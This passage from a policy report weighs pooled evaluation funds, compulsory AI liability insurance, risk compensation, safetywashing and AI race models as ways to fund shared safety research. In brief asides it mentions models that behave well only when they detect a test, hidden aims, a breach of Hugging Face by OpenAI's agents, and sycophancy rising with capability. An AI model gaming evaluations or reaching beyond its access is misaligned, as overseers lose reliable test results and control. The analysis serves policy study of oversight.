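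Embedding also leaves open who pays. If METR supplies the team and keeps its policy of refusing company money, its donors will pay for oversight that Anthropic could easily afford. If Anthropic pays the team directly, it becomes in effect the evaluators' employer. A shared fund would avoid both problems.

### One pool for writing and running tests

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Does it pay for new tests? | Does it pay for running them? | Main weakness |
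|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired under the White House accord | The developer | Hardly | Yes | The developer can choose a lenient auditor |
| Evaluator that refuses company money | Charities | Yes, if donors are willing | For some models | Developers control access |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Yes | For some models | Budgets and priorities change |
| Voluntary industry body, such as the planned Standards Authority | Its members | Probably | Probably | Members can leave or weaken the tests |
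| Compulsory pool with assigned evaluators | Every frontier developer, with some public money | Yes | Yes | It needs a law |

Of these options, a compulsory pool is the best way to both fund evaluations and keep evaluators independent. It makes every developer contribute to tests that all of them can use, and it stops a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator. The law that created the pool could also guarantee evaluators access to models, which funding alone can't secure.

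The cost would be small. Suppose writing and updating tests costs $30 million a year, and running them on 20 new models costs $1 million per model. (These figures are also invented.) The $50 million total is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annual revenue at their third-quarter 2026 pace.

How the pool divides the bill matters more to small companies. If developers paid an equal fee for each model, it would be $2.5 million per model. A developer with $100 million in revenue and two new models would owe $5 million, or 5% of its revenue. If it instead paid the same share of revenue as Anthropic and OpenAI, it would owe about $46,000. Charging by revenue would therefore partly answer the complaint about a cartel.

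Developers should probably not be the only ones paying for new tests, because they all benefit if the tests are easy. The government could pay half of the $30 million and let a separate committee choose the projects, following the model of the Health Effects Institute. The government's $15 million would be less than half the size of the Alignment Project. Setting the pass marks requires judgment more than computing power, so public money could pay for all of that work, as the Council on Foreign Relations writers recommend.

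The pool would then pay a fixed fee for each evaluation, assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat some of the tests. It would need several competent teams to choose from, so part of the early money might have to go to training them.

The six companies that signed the accord could try a version of this without waiting for a law. They have already promised to pay for auditors. Putting the fees into a common fund and letting an outsider assign the auditors would cost them little more than hiring auditors separately, but each company would have to give up choosing its own auditor.

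## Could liability and insurance make developers fund shared research?

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes to others. Developers that expect to pay have a financial reason to prevent the harm, so they may fund research they would otherwise leave to someone else. Unlike a levy, liability doesn't fix how much a company spends on safety. It could make the $100 million method from the earlier example worth more to each developer, narrowing the gap between the method's value to the industry and its value to the public. The increase might be enough for a joint project to pay for itself.

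### What a company can lose

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $50 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion. If research that halved the risk cost $10 billion, it would save society $25 billion but save the owners at most $2.5 billion, so they would refuse to fund it.

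The owners have even less reason to limit the damage. An emergency control that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $40 billion to society but nothing to the owners, who would lose everything either way.

Higher valuations help somewhat. Anthropic's November listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, so its owners would have three times as much to lose as those in the example. But victims could collect far less than that, because much of the valuation reflects expected profits that a catastrophe would probably wipe out.

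One response is to make companies pay more while they still can. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends larger punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done, to deal with catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, a court could charge the developer for the disaster it risked. But the court would have to estimate how much harm the disaster would have done.

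Liability also gives developers little reason to share safety research with their rivals. A company pays for harm its own models cause, so publishing a method that helps rivals avoid lawsuits does not reduce its own liability.

### Why an insurer might pay for research

A liability insurer pays a company's damages in return for a yearly premium. Insurance can make the company less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers fight it by inspecting customers, charging the careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. LawAI, a legal research group, says insurers want safer customers because lower risks allow cheaper policies, which attract business, and because an insurer that has sold a policy keeps whatever it saves by preventing claims.

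An insurer that covers several developers also gains from research that helps them all. If the $100 million method prevented $40 million of claims against each of five developers, an insurer that covered all five would save $200 million.

Competition between insurers undermines this incentive. If five insurers covered one developer each, each would save $40 million and have reason to let the others pay for the research. Even an insurer that covered all five could lose them the next year to a rival that hadn't paid for it and could charge less. Trout cites studies consistent with this reasoning, which found that monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses.

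A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, avoids the problem. If all five developers belong to one, they share the cost of research through their premiums and get the savings back the same way. Rival insurers can do something similar through a joint underwriting association, in which they cover a risk together and split the claims. Both arrangements work only if developers can't leave for a cheaper insurer once the research is done.

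### Compulsory insurance as a joint research venture

Trout expected developers' limited assets to be the main reason for making them buy insurance, but concluded otherwise. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In the example above, that would raise the sum at stake from $500 billion to $520 billion, and the expected loss that someone has reason to prevent from $5 billion to $5.2 billion. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

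Trout sees more potential in an insurer's indifference to which developer wins the most customers. An insurer can require precautions that each developer would be afraid to take alone, and it can pay for research that each would leave to the others.

Whether insurers do this depends on the circumstances. From a survey of successes and failures in other industries, Trout concludes that they reduce harm most reliably when:

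- they cover a few large companies, since inspecting thousands of small ones costs too much
- the possible losses are too big for the insurer to wait and learn from claims
- the insurer specialises in one industry, ideally as a mutual
- it faces little competition from other insurers
- the law imposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful.

The last condition matters especially for research. Under the usual alternative, negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care, and courts judge that largely by what the rest of the industry does. A single insurer for the whole industry might then prefer that nobody find a better method, because it would raise the standard its customers must meet. Insurers can also find it cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent harm. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information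 about security breaches.

Trout's proposal follows from these conditions. It would require each of the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, including engineered weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have no reason to challenge the parent.

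Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Probably no one would sell cover above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint underwriting association if the developers didn't.

Either way, one organisation would cover every frontier developer. Requiring developers to buy its policies would in effect make them, or the insurers, join a research venture whose results they all share. If the mutual could offer $2 billion of cover at the same rates, five developers would together pay it $600 million to $1 billion a year. A tenth of that would provide $60–100 million a year for research, compared with about $36 million for the whole Alignment Project.

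Trout expects such an insurer to support dangerous-capability evaluations, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents and perhaps interpretability. It would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' existing products, and probably not for much of alignment theory either.

The insurer's losses are also capped, so it has less reason to fund research. Suppose each of the five developers has a 1% chance per year of causing $5 trillion of damage. Research that halved the risk would save the insurer $50 million a year in expected claims, because it never pays more than $2 billion per developer. The same research would save society $125 billion a year, and would save the developers' owners up to $12.5 billion if each company is worth $500 billion. A mutual whose members voted to protect their companies, and not only to reduce claims, would have reason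 to spend far more, though no private insurer would count the whole public benefit.

### Boilers

Insurers have paid for safety work in several industries, and Hartford Steam Boiler is one of the earliest American examples. Boiler explosions were common in the 1860s. The worst, on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,100 people. The company opened in Hartford, Connecticut, the next year. It sold insurance together with regular inspections, and owners who ignored the inspector could lose their coverage.

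Hartford spent much of its premium income on inspectors. The company also learned from their reports which designs and materials failed, and its engineers contributed to the boiler code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 1915. Because Hartford dominated the market, it kept much of the benefit of what it learned.

Boiler explosions became far rarer during the 20th century, but it is hard to say how much the insurer contributed. Steel improved, electric motors replaced many steam engines, and states began to regulate boilers after a 1905 explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people. An insurer that refuses to cover dangerous boilers will also have a good safety record, even if it makes no boiler safer.

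### Cars

In 1959 three insurance associations, whose members had about 80% of the American car insurance market, set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Those members stood to keep most of what the institute saved in claims. Trout points out that a few insurers can organise such work much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. Carmakers would also be less credible judges of their own cars.

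Insurers pay for the institute's research and crash tests, and the institute publishes the ratings. Its own analysis found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its first frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". That suggests the test measures real differences in safety, but we can't tell from it how many lives the institute saved, because carmakers might have improved their cars anyway and the government had published crash results since the late 1970s.

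A later test provides better evidence that the ratings change designs. In 2012 the institute began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side, and many manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. But some strengthened only the side being tested. When the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one performed as well. AI developers could likewise improve only what a published evaluation measures.

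Even car insurance has mixed effects on safety. Trout cites one study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer, and another that found strong evidence that drivers took less care because they had insurance.

### Nuclear power

Insurance for American nuclear plants is the closest parallel to Trout's proposal. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys liability insurance from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. Since 1975 the operators have also had to share any accident costs above that coverage. Together the two layers now provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount.

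In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against the whole industry, and within the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Operators' dues pay for inspections, training standards, research and the sharing of lessons from mishaps. The industry also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of outages. The insurer sells only to INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect its premiums.

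The average American reactor went from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and INPO depends on the regulator's power. INPO once forced out a utility's top executives by passing damaging information to the regulator. Both INPO and the regulator also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

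Two details of the nuclear case are discouraging for AI. Operators had liability insurance and shared responsibility for large accidents before 1979, but they built a serious safety organisation only after the meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. Trout suggests this may be partly because they owed nothing towards the shared layer until after an accident, whereas members of the mutual pay premiums in advance. The operators' common reputation also gave them a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence emerged, other operators pressed the owner to settle out of court.

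The best evidence that insurance itself reduces harm comes from fuel stations in Michigan and oil and gas companies in Texas. When Michigan closed the public fund that paid to clean up leaking fuel tanks, station owners had to buy private insurance at prices that reflected their risk. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks fell by more than 20%. In Texas, Judson Boomhower found that small oil and gas companies polluted less once they had to carry cover for damage they might otherwise have avoided paying for by going bankrupt. Both improvements came from making each company bear more of its own risk, so they aren't evidence that insurers will fund shared research.

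### Why AI is harder to insure

Insurers set prices from past claims, and nobody has made a claim for an AI catastrophe. They may still be able to price the risk. Nuclear insurers had no record of meltdowns either, but they built models of the risk once the government had pushed them into the market. Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers price a danger reasonably well if they know about it, even when they are unsure how likely it is. They do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the long Covid-19 lockdowns.

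A harder problem is that AI can harm many people at once. Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which can pass thousands of faulty products where a tired human inspector might pass one, leading to thousands of identical claims. Similarly, five developers that used the same flawed safety method could all face claims in the same week.

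The largest disasters are too big for insurers to cover. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, less than a quarter of the damage in the $5 trillion example.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers. It would also sell catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but take their money if a specified disaster happens. If damage still exceeded what the responsible company could pay, the rest of the industry would share the remainder. For example, if one of five developers was worth $500 billion and caused $1 trillion of damage, the other four would owe $125 billion each. Sharing losses this way would give every developer a strong reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. It would also make careful companies pay for a reckless one, so they would need some power to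 inspect it.

Trout has proposed elsewhere that the government insure developers against damage beyond any private cover and charge each developer according to its risk. The premiums would work much like a levy, and the government could spend them on safety research.

### AI insurance in late 2026

Insurers are moving away from AI risk. Most older policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered it by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI.

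Insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage is far from complete. Most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*), which leaves customers and insurers to argue over each claim. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some companies, including Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, sell policies specifically for AI. As of Trout's 2025 survey, these covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers, such as a chatbot's bad advice. Businesses will buy that protection without being legally required to, but selling it gives insurers little reason to study catastrophes.

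Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was smaller than the $2 billion of cover Trout would require for catastrophes alone.

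The law is also unsettled. The Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing law would work better. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that when an AI agent causes harm, few precedents show whether the developer or the business that used it has to pay. Until courts or Congress settle this, insurers can't easily price a policy or decide which research would reduce claims.

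Some members of Congress want to settle the question of AI developers' liability by statute. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

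Either change could increase developers' demand for insurance. But a duty of care usually leads to a negligence rule, which gives an industry-wide insurer less reason to fund research that raises the standard of care. And if developers could still insure themselves through captive insurers they own, the largest would probably do so, and a joint insurer would then lack the customers best able to pay for its research.

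## Could paying for shared safety research make AI less safe?

Safety research that someone else pays for could make developers less careful, just as insurance can make people less careful. If a published method halved the chance that a model would cause a disaster, a developer might release a more powerful model sooner, leaving the public no safer. The research might also replace work that developers would have done anyway, mainly make models more capable, or lead people to trust AI more than they should.

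### Risk compensation

People sometimes take more risks because something has become safer, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, distinguishes this from crowding out, in which developers do less safety work of their own. With risk compensation, they build or release more dangerous models. RLHF may have had this effect by making models reliable enough for companies to release more capable ones.

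How developers respond depends partly on the "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe AI system over an equivalent unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, and a disaster hurts all of them. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster (*s*) and its performance (*p*) are:

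s = A × x^α / p^θ

p = B × y^β

Here *x* is the computing power the developer uses for safety and *y* is what it uses for performance. *A* and *B* set how much each use achieves, and *α* and *β* set how quickly the returns diminish. The safety tax is *θ*. When it is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe.

A subsidy that makes computing cheaper for everyone improves safety only if *α* is greater than *θ* × *β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and the subsidy leads every developer to double both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster then rise by about 19% if *θ* is 0.5, but fall by about 29% if *θ* is 2.

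A large enough subsidy to a single developer always improves safety, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful, provided it has no other reason to hurry. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, because the rivals take less care in order to keep up. When the safety tax is fairly high, helping the developer that is already ahead works better, because it relieves the pressure on that developer. When the tax is very high, a modest subsidy to any developer reduces safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many settings but did not prove them.

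Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. But this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment tested risks to the players themselves, not to outsiders.

Subsidising computing power is awkward because developers can also use it for work other than safety. Shared safety research instead raises *A*, the amount of safety that a given amount of computing produces. The formulas imply that this helps, though less than it first appears. If *α* is 0.5 and disasters are already unlikely, a discovery that doubles *A* improves the odds of avoiding one by about 59%. The odds would double if developers changed nothing, but developers cut their safety computing by about 37% because they have less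 left to gain from it.

Small safety discoveries could even make AI less safe. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) put a related model online, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, to explore why a breakthrough might leave AI systems as risky as before. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, safety advances help most reliably when companies are careless, because such companies already push performance as far as they can and can't respond by pushing it further. Companies that hold back for the sake of safety have room to speed up, so in their case only the largest advances are sure to help.

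Frontier developers sometimes hold back a model from release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A better safeguard against misuse would probably have let the company release it sooner. The earlier release would have been good if the safeguard worked as well as Anthropic believed.

### Would developers have done the work anyway?

Studies of research grants in other fields found little sign of complete crowding out, but crowding out may be more common in AI safety because companies do safety research only until more would be unprofitable. If a charity supplies some of the research they need, they can stop sooner. Travel agencies in Tsoy's model do this when their AI provider spends more on safety.

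Visible failures push companies and governments to act, as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to have done in 2026. So research that prevents small failures may also weaken the pressure to prevent large ones. If so, even research that no company would have paid for could achieve little in the long run.

Both versions of the argument are much weaker when applied to research on alignment theory or on ways to verify an international treaty, because customers don't demand that work and it prevents few visible failures today.

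Even for work close to a product, shared research would completely replace developers' own safety research only in the extreme case where they aim for a fixed level of safety and keep all of the savings. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers instead keep part of the safety improvement. A published method also reaches companies that do little safety research of their own and so have little to cut.

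The argument that small failures serve as useful warnings is harder to answer, but it is a poor reason to withhold funding. Small failures harm people, and nobody can ensure that they stay small as models become more capable. Even a strong response to them might do nothing about models' hidden aims. A funder who wants governments to notice failures can pay for incident reporting instead of letting failures happen.

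### Safetywashing

Research labeled "safety" can still mainly make models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this in the benchmarks researchers use to measure progress on safety. Several members of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the SafeBench competition.

They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

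| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
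| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |

A developer can therefore improve its score on several "safety" benchmarks by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. They give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. One part of BBQ asks questions whose answers are clear from the text, and its creators included that part only for comparison. Google DeepMind still reported results on that part as a safety measure, even though scores on it have a 77% correlation with ability.

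A safety benchmark's correlation with ability also depends on how it is scored. Two common ways to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave correlations of 20% and 96% on the same questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition is a bad guide to which research is distinct from capabilities, and recommend reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark.

But a high correlation doesn't prove that the research behind a benchmark is useless. If a new method added ten points to every model's honesty score, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation wouldn't change. The figures come from models available in 2024, which were much weaker than today's, so some have probably changed.

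Some work that improves performance also helps safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. Suppose models that reason in a form people can read are slower than models that don't. Making readable reasoning faster would count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's rule, but it would also lower the safety tax, giving developers less reason to abandon a design that people can monitor.

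### False confidence

Research can also do harm by persuading people that it has achieved more than it has. The model by Jensen and colleagues includes developers that overestimate how easy safety is, and its formulas can be used to estimate the harm. Suppose a project convinces every developer that it has doubled *A* when it has changed nothing. With the same numbers as before, the developers cut their safety computing by 37%, and the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 21%. The research would have to raise *A* by at least 26% to make up for the cut.

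Inflated credit ratings misled people before the 2008 financial crisis, and AI evaluations could do the same. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it would pass, and its developer might then give it more freedom.

But spending less on evaluations wouldn't make people more cautious. Without them, regulators and customers would have to rely on the developer's word or on how the model seems to behave. Good tests also reveal problems, as the independent checks on Gujarat's factories did. Ren and colleagues could find that more capable models were more sycophantic only because someone had written a test for sycophancy. The danger comes from tests that look stronger than they are, so a funder should pay other teams to try to defeat them.

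### Can better safety research slow a race?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance their capability at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety level rises at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1 and outside the firms' control. A disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, but only while at least one firm's capability exceeds the safety level. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does.

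The firms can either race forever or pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety once they reach the safety level. In the simplest version, the disaster rate beyond the safety level is a constant, *λ*:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they pace themselves.
- If λ is between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

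Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.4. The firms race if safety advances at 50% of the maximum speed, might race or hold back at 70%, and hold back at 90%. Faster safety progress encourages restraint because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. But if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily as the firms move further ahead of safety, they may race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

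This result depends on continuing progress. A single breakthrough would raise the safety level once, and firms below that level would race until they reached it. A funder who wants to encourage restraint should therefore prefer a steady programme to one large project.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide new models from each other. If they can do so for six months and safety advances at half speed, a cheating firm can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies could shorten this delay.

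*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less hopeful result about how developers respond to safety research. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Reaching very advanced AI early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three wipes out all of them. Gan starts from the same scenario as the earlier work on safety's share of computing, in which 50% goes to capabilities and very advanced AI takes 18 months to reach, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint profit, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

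To separate the causes of the excess speed, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, *κ* is how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule, the developers would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Half a point of the 8-point gap between the two figures arises because each developer ignores the danger to the others, and the other 7.5 points come from competition for the prize.

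Competition doesn't explain that much of the catastrophe risk, because the two causes reinforce each other. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to competition on average, or 44% if the scenario starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe. Gan also set the strength of competition to reproduce the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that real competition is that strong.

The same model gives an estimate of risk compensation. When safety research becomes more productive, the developers race faster and lose part of the benefit:

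| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers kept the same speed | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 44% |

Developers offset between 26% and 34% of the improvement. When Gan instead cuts the research's productivity by a quarter, they race as fast as they can and the risk rises to 89%.

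*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

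In this model, when there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below that number, giving every firm more resources can make AGI safer as well as bring it sooner. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that, in the same model, a government project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful.

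All three models imply that rivalry makes developers go faster than they would if they acted together. Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more divided industry is more dangerous. In the main version of Gan's model, two developers devote 11% of their computing to capabilities, three devote 50% and four devote 95%, the most the model allows.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh largely because their models make different assumptions about danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid danger entirely by not advancing beyond the current level of safety, so they have a reason to wait. In Gan's model, developers can only reduce the danger, and each chooses a single level of research for the whole period. Yet in every case Gan reports, making safety research more productive lowers the risk, even after developers speed up. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to expect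 less from safety funding, but only a weak reason to stop it.

### What a funder could require

A funder can reduce these dangers through the terms of a grant. The simplest condition is open publication, which lets outsiders check a method and lets developers that would never have paid for it benefit too. The grant should also require researchers to publish the method's failures, because not knowing them leads to false confidence.

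Gan's result on full openness doesn't justify funding and publishing capabilities research in the name of safety. In the model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they release, none of which a single grant can change.

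Reviewing projects for capability gains would address safetywashing. Researchers could test a method on models of several sizes and report how it changes safety and general ability. If a larger model without the method does just as well on the safety test, the project has probably added little. Reviewers should still be able to approve work that makes a safe design cheaper to use, and they could restrict access to the details of work that mainly helps build stronger models.

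Requiring adoption is harder, because a funder can't attach conditions to a paper that anyone can read. It can attach them to something it can withhold, such as cheap computing or a payment for using the method. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying computing discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. The contract for such a discount or payment could also require a developer to maintain its own safety spending, which would limit crowding out.

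The effect of a safety requirement depends on which company has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a business that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use. Suppose they split the revenue evenly and each finds it worthwhile to add 0.5 units of safety, on an invented scale, so the product reaches 1. A new rule then requires only the business to make sure the product reaches 0.9. The developer can now add nothing, because the business will do all the work to keep selling the product. The product ends up at 0.9, less safe than without the rule.

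Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both companies can avoid this and even leave both better off. A funder paying for adoption should therefore require the developer to apply the method to the model before other businesses build on it.
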